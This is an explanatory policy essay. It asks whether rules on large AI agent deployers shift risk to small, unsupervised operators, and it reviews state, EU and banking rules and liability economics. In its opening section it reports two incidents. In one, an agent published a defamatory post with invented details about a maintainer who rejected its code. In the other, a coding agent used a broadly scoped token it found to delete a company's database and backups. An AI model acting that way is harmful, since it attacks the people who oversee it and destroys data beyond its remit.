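# Will regulating large AI deployers push agent risk onto small, unsupervised operators?

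## What would it mean for agent risk to move to small operators?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by taking actions through tools, with limited human supervision. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) uses much the same definition. Tools are the software through which an agent acts on the world outside the model. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng et al., 2025) gives fetching information from a website and clicking a button as examples of such actions. Most current agents are built around a language model. The surrounding software gives the model a goal and a record of the work so far, the model writes the next action, and the software executes it and returns the result to the model. This repeats until the agent finishes or somebody stops it.

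Large firms, freelancers and hobbyists all run agents. One objection to strict rules on large firms is that risky uses would move to individuals and small businesses that nobody supervises. When a rule causes a risky activity to move from regulated to less regulated parties, this is called risk migration.

### From the model to the person who runs it

In February 2026 an agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a code change to matplotlib, a Python plotting library with about 130 million downloads a month. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the request because the project requires every contribution to have a human behind it who can show that they understand the code. The agent then went through Shambaugh's coding history, looked up personal information about him and published a blog post that accused him of prejudice and insecurity and presented some invented details as fact. Shambaugh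 wrote in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that he knew of no earlier incident of this kind outside a laboratory test.

The person running the agent later came forward anonymously, and Shambaugh's follow-up post, *The Operator Came Forward*, reproduces their account. The operator said they had asked the agent to find bugs in scientific software, fix them and submit the fixes. They had also told it to schedule its own reminders and keep a blog, then mostly left it alone, supervising it only through replies of five to ten words, such as "you respond, dont ask me". The agent kept running for six days after the attack. Nobody can check this account because it is anonymous. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote the post without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that there was no agent at all.

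An agent like this involves several parties. The developer is the organisation that trains the AI model. The software maker builds the program that turns the model into an agent, in this case OpenClaw, free software that people install on their own machines. The deployer is the person or organisation that puts the AI system to use, so a bank running an agent and MJ Rathbun's operator are both deployers. That operator switched between models from several developers, so that no single developer could see everything the agent was doing. Other OpenClaw agents use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's involvement. In theory the deployer is responsible for what the agent does, but Shambaugh had no way of finding out who the deployer was.

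Gardhouse and colleagues observe that developers generally have more technical expertise and resources, while software makers and deployers better understand the setting the agent works in. A developer cannot fully foresee the risks that arise when somebody connects its model to a particular set of tools.

A business incident two months later also involved a developer, a software maker and a deployer. PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental firms, was using the coding program Cursor with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The agent deleted PocketOS's production database and backups, causing a 30-hour outage, as Computing reported in *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. Anthropic was the developer, Cursor was the software maker's product, and PocketOS was the deployer. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*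 gives the account of Railway, PocketOS's cloud host. According to Railway, the agent found an access token on the user's machine that opened the whole account, and used it to send a deletion command that took effect immediately. Railway recovered the data, then changed its system so that such deletions can be reversed for 48 hours.

Here, a large deployer is one that has compliance staff and an authority that regularly examines it. Banks are the standard example. A small operator is an individual or small business that runs agents and has neither. The distinction depends more on supervision than on headcount, so a licensed bank with forty employees is not a small operator. The person behind MJ Rathbun clearly is one, and PocketOS very probably is. Many firms fall between the two categories, such as a software company with three hundred employees, one lawyer and no regulator, and work that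 leaves the banks could just as easily go to these firms.

### The comparison with banks

The best-developed version of the migration argument concerns lending. A capital requirement makes a bank fund part of its assets with shareholders' money instead of deposits and other debt, so that shareholders bear the losses when loans go bad. In *Understanding the EU banking sector's capital framework*, Dzezulskis, Libertucci and McPhilemy (2026) put the core requirement for the large banks under European Central Bank supervision at about 11.2% of assets, weighted by their risk. A €1,000 loan that counts at full weight thus needs about €112 from shareholders. Shareholders expect a higher return than depositors do, so the loan costs more to provide, and a nonbank (a lender or fund that does bank-like business without a bank's licence or capital rules) may be able to undercut the bank. In *When Regulation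 Reshapes Markets*, Bowman (2026), the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, blames excessive requirements for the fall in banks' share of US corporate lending from 48% in 2015 to 29% in 2025. By analogy, if a rule makes a bank test its agents and have a human approve their actions, the work may go to someone who does neither. The analogy is loose in at least one respect, because a freelancer can take over some of a bank's agent work with a laptop and a subscription, without the large amount of money a nonbank needs to take over its loans.

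### Three claims in one

Someone who predicts that a rule on large firms will push agent risk onto small operators, and that the rule will therefore backfire, is making three claims:

1. Activity moves to small operators because of the rule.
2. The activity is more dangerous where it lands.
3. Total harm rises as a result.

The argument that AI activity would move rests so far mostly on reasoning about incentives. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) describes how firms under heavier obligations have reason to shift functions to other organisations or pass risk on to downstream users, after which harm reappears elsewhere in altered form. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026), which proposes a way to supervise the leading AI laboratories, warns that stringent rules could push work underground as "shadow AI". That is plausible, but the warning does not establish how large the effect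 would be. The term also covers more than migration, since it usually refers to staff using tools that their employer has not approved. If an accountant at a bank secretly runs her own agent, she evades the rule but the risk stays inside the bank.

The effect may also be small. European authorities raised some capital requirements after the pandemic, and Dzezulskis and colleagues report only a modest effect on credit supply, because banks already held more capital than the rules required. A large firm with a well-run compliance department might absorb a new rule on agents in the same way.

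If agent activity does move to small operators, it will not necessarily become more dangerous. Bowman wants lighter capital rules for banks, but she also thinks that some riskier lending is better kept outside them, with lenders that have more stable funding and less debt. Small and large operators of agents are likely to differ in how much care they take and how much their agents can access. MJ Rathbun's operator took very little care. But a freelancer's agent may have access to one laptop and a few clients' files, while a bank's agent may have access to millions of accounts, so a careless freelancer could still do less damage per task than a careful bank. Whether care or access matters more presumably varies from task to task. Anecdotes about bad operators cannot settle the question, because they come without a count of the tasks that went fine.

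Even proof that risk had migrated would not settle what to do about it. Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, dissented from the recent cuts in large banks' capital requirements. In *Deregulating in a Financial Boom* (2026), he reaches the opposite conclusion to Bowman's. He would respond to the growth of nonbanks by regulating their unsafe practices more, while keeping the rules for banks strong.

### Growth that no rule caused

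Small operators would be running more agents every year even without regulation, because models have become cheap and the software easy to use. According to United Nations University's *the lobster in the machine*, the frameworks available before OpenClaw required users to write code, whereas afterwards anyone who could type a WhatsApp message could run an agent. Abdelwahab reports that many people now come to Railway through an agent, and that their experience varies much more than that of the engineers for whom the company designed its platform. Neither PocketOS nor MJ Rathbun's operator was doing work that a rule had driven out of a large firm, so their cases help show how dangerous small operators are but are not evidence that regulation pushes agent work onto them.

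Migration is the difference between what small operators do under the rule and what they would have done over the same period without it. Suppose they run 100 million agent tasks in the year before a rule takes effect and 300 million in the year after. If they would have reached 290 million anyway, the rule moved 10 million tasks to them. Comparing only the two years would put migration at 200 million tasks, 20 times the actual figure.

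Banking statistics can be misread in the same way. The Financial Stability Board (2025), an international body that monitors the financial system, found that nonbanks grew by 9.4% in 2024, double the pace of banks, and held 51% of global financial assets, or $256.8 trillion. These figures do not show that activity moved from banks to nonbanks, because the nonbank share was similar to its level before the pandemic and the Board linked the year's growth to rising asset prices and investors' appetite for risk. Bowman's drop from 48% to 29% is also a before-and-after figure, and economists have needed more detailed lending data to isolate the part that capital rules caused.

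### Counting the harm

Whether total harm rises is a matter of arithmetic, given the right inputs. Set the harm from large firms' agents before the rule at 1. The rule causes a share x of their activity to leave. On the activity that stays, harm falls by a fraction c, because the firms now take more care. A share m of what left reappears at small operators, and the rest stops altogether. Each task that reappears does k times as much harm as it used to do. The activity that stayed then contributes (1 − x)(1 − c), the activity that reappeared contributes x·m·k, and the sum is:

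**Harm relative to before = (1 − x)(1 − c) + x·m·k**

This example uses x = 0.2, c = 0.4 and m = 0.5, which are illustrative values not drawn from data on agents. The large firms now cause 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 of the old harm, and the small operators add 0.2 × 0.5 × k = 0.1k. At k = 3, the total is 0.78, so harm has fallen by 22% even though every task that moved became three times as dangerous. The rule increases total harm only if k is above 5.2.

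If nobody had left, the same rule would have cut harm to 0.60. Migration at k = 3 therefore removes 0.18 of a possible 0.40 reduction, a little under half. For a wide range of k, from 1.2 to 5.2, these inputs imply that migration reduces the rule's benefit but does not eliminate it. Below 1.2, the departures reduce harm further, because half of the departed activity has stopped.

Setting the total equal to 1 and solving for k gives the general break-even point: k = [1 − (1 − x)(1 − c)] / (x·m). It is sensitive to x, c and m.

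| Share that leaves (x) | Cut in harm on what stays (c) | Share of leavers that reappears (m) | Break-even k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 17.2 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 5.2 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 3.2 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 2.8 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 | 2.6 |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 1 | 1.15 |

If 5% of the activity leaves, small operators would have to be about 17 times as dangerous as large firms to cancel the rule's benefit. But if 40% leaves, all of it reappears among small operators, and the remaining firms become barely safer, the rule fails even if small operators are only slightly more dangerous. A critic of a rule therefore has to show more than that small operators are careless, and a defender has to show that the rule makes large firms substantially safer.

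The formula treats the tasks that leave as no riskier than the ones that stay, which probably makes the rule look better than it is. Firms may well drop their riskiest uses first, since those attract the heaviest obligations. In that case x should be the share of the old harm that the departing tasks caused, not their share of all tasks. If the departing fifth of tasks had caused half of the harm, x becomes 0.5, the break-even point drops from 5.2 to 2.8, and at k = 3 total harm rises to 1.05. The formula also leaves out the value of the work that stops, which a full assessment of the rule would have to count against it.

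It also counts average harm, which doesn't show whether failures happen together. If a thousand small operators each have a 1% chance of a serious failure in any year, and their failures are independent, about ten fail every year. If they all depend on one model with a hidden flaw, there may be no failures for decades and then a thousand at once. The average is ten a year in both cases, so both add the same amount to the sum above, but a thousand simultaneous failures could overwhelm insurers, cloud hosts and customers who would cope easily with ten. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) lists correlated behaviour by agents, and dependence on a few cloud and model providers, among the new systemic risks.

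## Which rules bind large firms and leave small operators out?

The migration argument depends on large firms having duties that small operators doing the same work escape. If a bank and a freelancer have the same duties for a task, the rules give nobody a reason to move it. As of December 2026, most AI-specific law imposes similar duties on large and small deployers, and the best-known size thresholds apply to developers instead. In some sectors an authority examines large deployers, but that is a different kind of burden from a written rule on agents.

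### State laws on frontier models

California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, covers "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) uses the same threshold, according to Gluck's *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*. Anyone who trains such a model is a frontier developer, but most of the duties fall on large frontier developers, which have more than $500 million in annual revenue, including that of their affiliates.

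A large frontier developer must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The definition can cover an agent that, without meaningful human intervention, does something that would be a crime if a person did it, but only if the harm reaches that scale. The harm from MJ Rathbun's blog post and PocketOS's 30-hour outage was far below that threshold.

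Frontier developers below the revenue threshold have lighter duties. They must publish a transparency report when they release a model and report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. California's civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation applies only to large frontier developers. The two states' laws mostly require disclosure, and Gluck notes that neither explicitly requires a developer to run any specific test.

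New York's law took its present form in an amendment signed in March 2026, according to *The new frontier* (2026), an article from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the trade news site CIO Dive. Illinois became the third state with such a statute on 6 July 2026, when Governor Pritzker signed SB 315, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes the same definitions and thresholds with one large addition, a compulsory audit by an independent third party. The audit requirement starts in 2028, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

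In the California and New York laws, "deploy" means making a frontier model available to others, as a developer does when it releases one. A bank that runs thousands of agents on a model it bought has no duties under any of the three statutes, and neither does a freelancer. The statutes may change what models cost or what they will do, but any such change would affect both the bank and the freelancer.

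### Federal control over releases

The US government also targets developers. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. In practice the government has been stricter, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026). On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

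Nobody outside the process knows exactly where the threshold for blocking a model release lies. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation writes in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, its blueprint for federal legislation, that the administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". When a developer withdraws a model, customers of every size lose it, so this process does not favour small deployers over large ones.

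Congress may replace these rules. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported in September that Senate negotiators want a duty of care for AI firms and a federal power to block unsafe models. Their draft would also override state AI laws, which puts the three frontier statutes in doubt, and perhaps the Colorado and California rules described below.

### The EU AI Act

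The European Union's AI Act fits the migration argument better, because it puts duties on deplo​yers, which it distinguishes from "providers". A provider develops an AI system, or has somebody develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. For an agent, that is usually the software maker, including a developer that sells its own agent. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional use. A bank that runs an agent is therefore a deployer, and so is a freelancer who runs one for a client, but a hobbyist who runs the same agent at home is not.

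Most of the EU AI Act's duties concern high-risk systems. The provider of such a system must manage its risks, document it, design it so that people can oversee it, and put it through a conformity assessment before it goes on the market. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it runs, and keep its logs for at least six months. A deployer that uses the system to make or help make decisions about people must generally tell them so. Public bodies, and firms that use AI to score people's credit or price their life or health insurance, must also assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it. None of these deployer duties has a headcount or revenue threshold.

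Small firms can also submit simplified technical documentation and get priority access to regulators' test environments, and the very smallest can run a simpler quality-management system. Their maximum fines are lower too. A large firm that breaks a deployer's duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, while for small and medium-sized firms the limit is whichever is lower. The maximum is €300 million for a firm with €10 billion in turnover and €30,000 for one with €1 million, which is 3% of turnover in both cases.

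Many agents fall outside the high-risk class because the Act classifies a system mainly by its intended purpose. A system is high-risk if it is one of certain regulated products, such as medical devices, or a safety component of one, or if its purpose is on a list that includes hiring, credit scoring, school admissions, critical infrastructure, policing and border control. An agent that fixes code, books travel, answers email or reconciles invoices does none of these things. Taking many steps without a human or holding passwords does not by itself change an agent's class. A coding agent that can wipe a production database, as PocketOS's did, is not high-risk for that reason alone. Even a system with a listed purpose can be exempt if it performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task and poses no significant risk, unless it profiles people.

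One provision weighs more heavily on small operators than on large firms. Anyone who gives a high-risk purpose to a general-purpose system that is not high-risk becomes its provider. A two-person recruitment agency that tells an ordinary office AI agent to rank job applicants could therefore take on a provider's full duties, while a bank that buys a purpose-built hiring system has only a deployer's duties. It is unclear whether any authority would notice what the recruitment agency was doing.

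None of the high-risk duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the Act, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and 2 August 2028 for regulated products (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). A European firm that hands agent work to a small contractor today may be preparing for these duties, but it cannot yet be escaping them.

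### Colorado dropped its exemption and California has one

The Act that the Colorado General Assembly (2024) passed two years earlier would have been a good test of whether risk migrates to small operators. It required deployers of high-risk AI to run a risk-management programme, assess each system's impact and publish a statement about their systems online. Deployers with fewer than 50 full-time employees were exempt from those three duties if they did not train the system on their own data, kept to the uses the developer intended, and made the developer's impact assessment available to consumers. Exempt deployers still had to notify people about automated decisions and offer an appeal against adverse ones.

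That law never took effect. The AI company xAI challenged it in court in April 2026, the US Justice Department moved to join the case, and Colorado's attorney general agreed to delay enforcement, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2026). In May the legislature passed a replacement.

The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), has no exemption for small deployers. From 1 January 2027 it applies to anyone doing business in the state who uses automated technology that materially influences a decision about a person's education, job, home, credit, insurance, health care or public benefits. The deployer must give notice beforehand and explain an adverse outcome within 30 days. It must also tell people how to correct wrong data, offer human review "to the extent commercially reasonable", and keep records for three years.

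Colorado closed the gap between large and small deployers largely by requiring less of large ones. It dropped the risk programmes and impact assessments for everyone, and the remaining duties resemble the notices and appeals that small deployers already owed under the 2024 law. A landlord with three flats who lets an agent rank applicants now has the same duties as a property company with three thousand, apart from whatever may be excused under the term "commercially reasonable". The main exemptions go to parties already covered by other rules. Insurers subject to the state's rules on algorithms count as compliant in their insurance business, and the new duties mostly do not apply to health providers and insurers covered by federal health-privacy law, except in employment decisions.

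California's new rules on automated decisions start on the same day, and they do exempt small firms. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that they apply only to a business that meets one of three tests: annual revenue of about $28 million, personal information on at least 100,000 consumers or households, or more than half its revenue from selling or sharing such information. A covered business must tell people before it uses the technology and, with exceptions, let them opt out or appeal to a human who can overturn the decision.

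Of the rules here, this one comes closest to what the migration argument describes. It covers a letting company with $40 million in revenue that has an agent choose tenants, but not one with $4 million, few records and no data sales. However, the larger company can avoid the rule more simply than by hiring the smaller one. The rule applies only where the technology makes the decision without human involvement, so the company can assign an employee who understands the output to review it alongside the other evidence, with authority to change the result. This takes staff time, but it is also roughly what a regulator would want.

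### Banks have examiners but no rule on agents

Banks are a fair test of the premise that large deployers are strictly overseen. On 17 April 2026 the three main federal bank regulators replaced their guidance on "model risk", the risk of losses from decisions based on quantitative models. The agencies expect the new text, given in the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though it may also matter to smaller banks that rely heavily on complex models. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes that the original guidance from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) had no asset threshold.

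The agencies are also unusually explicit that the new text is voluntary, promising not to criticise a bank for departing from it. The text excludes generative and agentic AI, which the agencies call "novel and rapidly evolving". It therefore covers a statistical formula that scores loan applicants but not an agent that handles payments.

A footnote in the guidance directs banks to choose controls for excluded tools using their own risk-management and governance practices, and regulators can still act against unsafe or unsound practices. They may go further. In *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin announcing the change, the OCC promised a request for information on banks' use of AI, including agents. By June regulators were questioning banks about their AI but were not yet prescriptive, according to The Financial Express' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial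 companies* (2026).

Examiners can ask a large American bank about any agent it runs, but the bank has no agent-specific standard to point to. This could make a cautious bank hold back more than it would under a clear rule, because its compliance staff cannot tell when they have done enough, but it could also make a bolder bank hold back less. No published figures show which effect is larger.

The table compares the position of large and small deployers under each set of rules.

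| Rules | Who has duties | Size test | Difference between large and small deployers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations | $500 million revenue for most duties | None, since neither has duties |
| Federal pre-release framework | Developers of top models | Not public | None |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties (from December 2027) | Providers and deployers | None for deployers | Lower maximum fines for small firms; hobbyists exempt |
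| Colorado SB 26-189 (from January 2027) | Developers and deployers | None | Little on paper |
| California automated-decision rules (from January 2027) | Businesses that use the technology | About $28 million revenue, or one of two data tests | Many small firms exempt |
| US bank model-risk guidance | Banks | Mainly above $30 billion in assets | Agents excluded, but examiners still oversee banks |

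### Small operators still have to obey the law

A small operator outside every rule in the table still has legal duties. Contract and negligence law apply to a freelancer whose agent deletes a client's files. Fraud, defamation and computer-crime laws apply to operators of any size. In Europe, data-protection law covers a sole trader who handles clients' personal data. Under the new Colorado Act, using automated technology excuses nobody from existing duties on discrimination or consumer protection. How courts assign liability for an agent's acts is a separate question.

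Some sector rules also apply to small firms. US law on equal access to credit covers anyone who regularly extends credit, and federal health-privacy law covers a one-doctor practice that bills insurers electronically. If a bank gave part of its lending work to a tiny lender's agent, discrimination law would still cover that work.

Nobody checks how small operators control their agents. A bank's examiner can find a badly controlled agent before it causes a loss. A freelancer usually faces legal consequences only after the damage, and only if the victim can work out whom to blame, which Shambaugh could not. If oversight of large firms pushes agent work to small operators, the difference in supervision is a more likely cause than the difference in written duties.

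### Are the size thresholds sensible?

Much of the cost of compliance is fixed, which is the usual argument for sparing small firms. Suppose documentation and testing cost $50,000 a year whatever the firm's size. That is 0.005% of annual revenue for a firm that takes in $1 billion and 10% for one that takes in $500,000. The smaller firm may stop using the technology, or keep using it and ignore the rule. Real figures are scarce. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, complains on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that Colorado's Department of Law has published no quantitative analysis of what its rules will cost. The Chamber is a business lobby, but without such an analysis, supporters of the Act will also find it hard to show that a three-person firm can afford to comply.

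Regulators' capacity seems the stronger argument. Colorado's Act covers deployers of every size, and the legislature gave the Department of Law $46,190 to implement it in the 2026–27 fiscal year, on the assumption that the department would need 0.4 of an extra full-time employee, or around 800 hours of work a year. If each inquiry took 40 hours and the employee did nothing else, the department could complete 20 a year. Crenshaw quotes the department's plan to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while businesses adapt. A small deployer in Colorado therefore has full duties but very little chance of being inspected. An exemption would at least have made that lack of oversight explicit, although the duties still give the attorney general something to enforce when a complaint arrives.

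ARI makes the capacity argument for developers. Its blueprint covers only a handful of rich developers, where ARI says the most serious risks are concentrated. Even so, ARI doubts that government examiners could continuously examine every developer as the number grows. Focusing on a few firms makes sense for models, because few organisations can afford the largest training runs and millions of agents depend on the resulting models. The case is much weaker for deployers, who are numerous and whose agents differ enormously in what they can access.

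The main objection to the thresholds is that revenue is a poor proxy for danger. A laboratory funded by investors and without customers could train a model as capable as any on the market and stay below the $500 million line in SB 53. It would have to produce a transparency report and incident reports, but would not have to publish a framework for catastrophic risk. ARI proposes a test that would cover such a laboratory: at least $100 million spent on training in the past year, combined with the 10^26 threshold. It acknowledges that computing power is also an imperfect proxy, because better algorithms may let models match today's frontier with less of it. ARI therefore wants the regulator to adjust the threshold regularly and eventually define frontier models by what they can do.

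Revenue and headcount are even worse proxies for risk among deployers, as PocketOS's outage suggests. A five-person software company can hold the records of hundreds of businesses, while a restaurant chain with a thousand staff may use agents only to draft rotas. California's threshold of 100,000 consumers or households covers a tiny firm that holds a lot of personal data, but it would miss a firm whose agent controls other companies' servers. Colorado's abandoned exemption had a similar safeguard, since small deployers lost it if they used the system for a purpose the developer had not intended.

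## Why would a rule on one firm move risk to another?

A rule on large deployers moves agent work to small operators only if four conditions hold at once: someone still wants an agent to do the work, a party outside the rule can supply it, switching to that party is easy, and the rule's burden on the large firm outweighs the firm's advantages over the small operator. Nobody seems to have measured any of these for agents, so for now we have to infer them from how agents work.

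### Four conditions

When a rule restricts agents, firms usually still need the work done, but they may not need an agent to do it. A bank that stops using an agent to reconcile its invoices, for example, can go back to clerks or ordinary accounting software. Demand for agents should hold up best for tasks that take a person hours and an agent minutes, such as fixing bugs or researching a market.

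Small operators can supply only part of this work because they often lack the access it requires. A freelancer can rent the same model as a bank and run it in free software, so skill at coding or searching documents is not much of a barrier. But an agent that moves money between customers' accounts needs the bank's credentials, and an agent that approves loans needs money to lend. The bank would have to provide these, and its examiner could ask it to justify doing so.

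Some clients can switch operators easily. A five-person firm that changes agent operators may only need to send some files and a password, whereas an oil company that changes carriers needs another tanker. A bank, however, will normally vet a supplier, negotiate a contract and settle who may see customer data, which on a small job could cost more than the bank saves by switching.

A rule is much more likely to outweigh a large firm's advantages if its cost grows with the number of tasks. For a firm that runs a million agent tasks a year, a fixed $50,000 a year for documentation and testing adds five cents per task. Requiring an employee to spend two minutes checking each task, at $60 an hour, adds $2 per task, however large the firm. Suppose better data and bulk discounts let the firm do a task for $1 less than a freelancer who checks nothing. The firm would keep the work under the documentation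 rule but might lose it under the checking rule. Human review is therefore the kind of duty most likely to push work to small operators, although it may also be the kind that prevents the most harm.

### Operators who cannot pay for the harm

Even a law that treats everyone alike can favour small operators, because they have less to lose. A party is judgment-proof when it has too few assets to pay for the harm it may cause. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000 who could face a $100,000 liability, and who will treat the accident as if it cost $30,000.

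Suppose a freelancer's agent has a 2% chance each year of destroying $100,000 worth of other people's data. Tighter permissions would halve that chance and cost her $500 a year in lost time. They are worth having, because they would prevent $1,000 of expected harm a year. But if she is liable for every accident (strict liability) and has only $30,000 to lose, they save her just 1% of $30,000, or $300 a year, so she does without them. A company with $10 million would adopt them, because it would have to pay for the full damage.

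The freelancer will also take on work she should turn down. Her agent causes $2,000 of expected harm a year and she bears $600 of it, so a year's work that earns her $1,000 looks worthwhile to her even though it does more harm than good. She is unlikely to buy insurance, because full cover at a fair price would cost $2,000, and $1,400 of that would pay for losses she could otherwise leave to the victims.

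The careful company spends $500 on precautions and expects to pay $1,000 in damages, a total of $1,500. Her total is $600, so she can charge $900 less without being any better at the job. In *The Judgment Proof Opportunity*, van ’t Veld, Rausser and Simon (1997) make the general argument that imposing liability is enough to put large firms at a disadvantage where size brings no savings in production or in preventing accidents. They also describe a Texas trader who, as Congress was removing limits on liability for oil spills in 1990, offered to own refiners' oil while it was at sea, and to bear the liability risk, for at least 10 cents a barrel.

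The result changes under a negligence rule, which makes people pay only if they took too little care. If the freelancer tightens her agent's permissions, she owes nothing after an accident, so she spends $500 on that precaution to avoid $600 in expected damages. The company also spends $500, so her price advantage disappears. In this example, she needs $25,000 in assets for the precaution to be worthwhile, compared with $50,000 under strict liability. Shavell proves in general that people take care at lower asset levels under negligence than under strict liability.

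The problem may be milder than the $30,000 example suggests, because negligence law covers much of the harm a freelancer's agent could do. But victims can recover damages only if they find the operator, which Shambaugh could not do, and show what went wrong. If they can do both only half the time, the freelancer's expected damages drop to $300 and she skips the precaution again.

### Hiring a contractor who cannot pay

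A large firm could try to exploit this by giving its riskiest agent work to a freelancer with few assets. *Liability and Organizational Choice* (Brooks, 2002) shows why that can cost the firm more than it saves.

In his example, an activity earns 100 unless there is an accident, in which case it earns nothing and causes 1,000 of damage. Careful work costs 10 and has a 1% chance of an accident, while careless work costs 2 and has a 2% chance. The firm could pay the full damages, but its supplier has only 500 and could pay about half.

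If the firm does the work itself, it expects to make 99 − 10 − 10 = 79 by being careful and 76 by being careless, so it chooses to be careful. If the supplier does the work, the two parties' joint profit is 98 − 2 − 10 = 86 when the work is careless and 84 when it is careful. Contracting out to a careless supplier therefore raises their profit by 7 and leaves the victims worse off.

Let q be the chance that the firm has to pay whatever the supplier cannot. Joint profit with a careless supplier then falls to 86 − 10q, and contracting out is no longer worthwhile once q exceeds 0.7. The firm cannot observe how careful the supplier is, and no bonus it can afford is large enough to make the supplier more careful.

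Brooks then doubles the damage to 2,000. The firm's own profit falls to 69, joint profit with the supplier becomes 86 − 30q, and the cut-off for q drops to about 0.57. At a q of 0.6, the firm would have contracted out before but now keeps the work. Brooks concludes that for any positive q, greater liability leads to less contracting out, but his numbers support this only when q is high. The gain from contracting out is 7 − 10q at the lower level of damage and 17 − 30q at the higher one, so when q is below 0.5, greater damage gives the firm more reason to use a contractor who cannot pay. At a q of 0.1, for example, the gain rises from 6 to 14.

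Oil shipping seems to have been a case of high q. Brooks found that the major oil companies carried more of their own crude after the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled 11 million gallons off Alaska and liability became stricter. Many observers had expected the stricter liability to leave US waters to operators with few assets.

For agents, q is uncertain. American firms are generally not liable for an independent contractor's negligence, but there are exceptions if the work is inherently dangerous, the firm keeps control of it, or the contractor is incompetent. A bank that supplies the passwords and directs a freelancer's agent might well count as keeping control. In one case that Brooks cites, the plaintiff could argue that Standard Oil controlled a contractor largely because the company had given it safety manuals. By the same logic, a bank that gives its freelancers good security rules for their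 agents could be increasing its own liability, and so have a reason to withhold them. Even if no court holds a firm liable, damage to its reputation can have the same effect as a judgment.

The client is often the victim, and then liability law matters less. If a contractor's agent wipes the client's own database, the client bears whatever the contractor cannot pay, as if q were 1. Clients should be most tempted to hire a judgment-proof operator when the harm falls on outsiders, such as people whose data leaks. Brooks's restraint also disappears when customers leave the large firm and hire a small operator directly, because then there is no richer party to sue.

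### Capital rules that leak

Banking economists have modelled migration in more detail, and they disagree about whether it makes the whole system riskier. *Shadow Banking and Bank Capital Regulation* (Plantin, 2014) models a bank that funds its loans by issuing claims that people use as money. If the loans go bad, businesses that expected customers to pay them with those claims must change their production plans. The bank ignores the cost to these businesses and borrows too much, so a regulator caps the share of the loans' risky payoff that can back its debt.

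Plantin then lets the bank sell further claims on the same loans, out of the regulator's sight, to a money market fund whose shares savers treat much like deposits. The fund knows that the bank may be selling because it has learned that its loans are bad, so the fund pays less than a claim on good loans is worth, which keeps this hidden market small. When the regulator tightens the cap, a larger share of the selling comes from banks that simply need cash, so the discount shrinks and the hidden market grows.

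Any remaining discount makes the outcome worse because the bank has to pass on more risk for each dollar it raises. Suppose a regulator cuts the claims that a bank may sell openly from $90 to $80, and the fund pays 80 cents for each dollar of claims. To replace the lost $10, the bank sells the fund $12.50 of claims. Savers' exposure to the bank's loans rises from $90 to $92.50, although the bank's official position looks safer.

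Plantin concludes that the best capital requirement is typically lower than it would be if the regulator could see everything. Tightening the requirement can also be defensible in his model, because it makes the banks that are unwilling to sell at a discount very safe. Loosening is more likely to be right when the bank's private information poses little risk to the fund, since the hidden market then works well.

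The same shift toward nonbanks can happen while the financial system becomes safer. In *Financial Regulation in a Quantitative Model of the Modern Banking System* (Begenau and Landvoigt, 2021), tighter capital requirements make savers value money-like debt more highly, whoever issues it, so nonbanks borrow more and grow. But the requirements also remove a subsidy that commercial banks get from deposit insurance, so nonbanks face less competitive pressure to take risks. When the model is fitted to US data, shadow banking grows but the system becomes safer overall, and the best capital requirement is about 16%.

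The two models differ on how the growth of the unregulated side affects total risk, and the same question applies to agents. Clients may hesitate to hire an unknown freelancer because they cannot tell a careful operator from a careless one. If a rule drove careful people out of large firms and into freelancing, clients would have less reason to hesitate and the unsupervised market would grow, much as Plantin's hidden market does, but those people would also raise its average level of care. It is unknown which effect would be larger. Agents also have no counterpart to the bank debt that people use as money, which is the source of the harm in Plantin's model.

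### When a developer leaves safety to its customers

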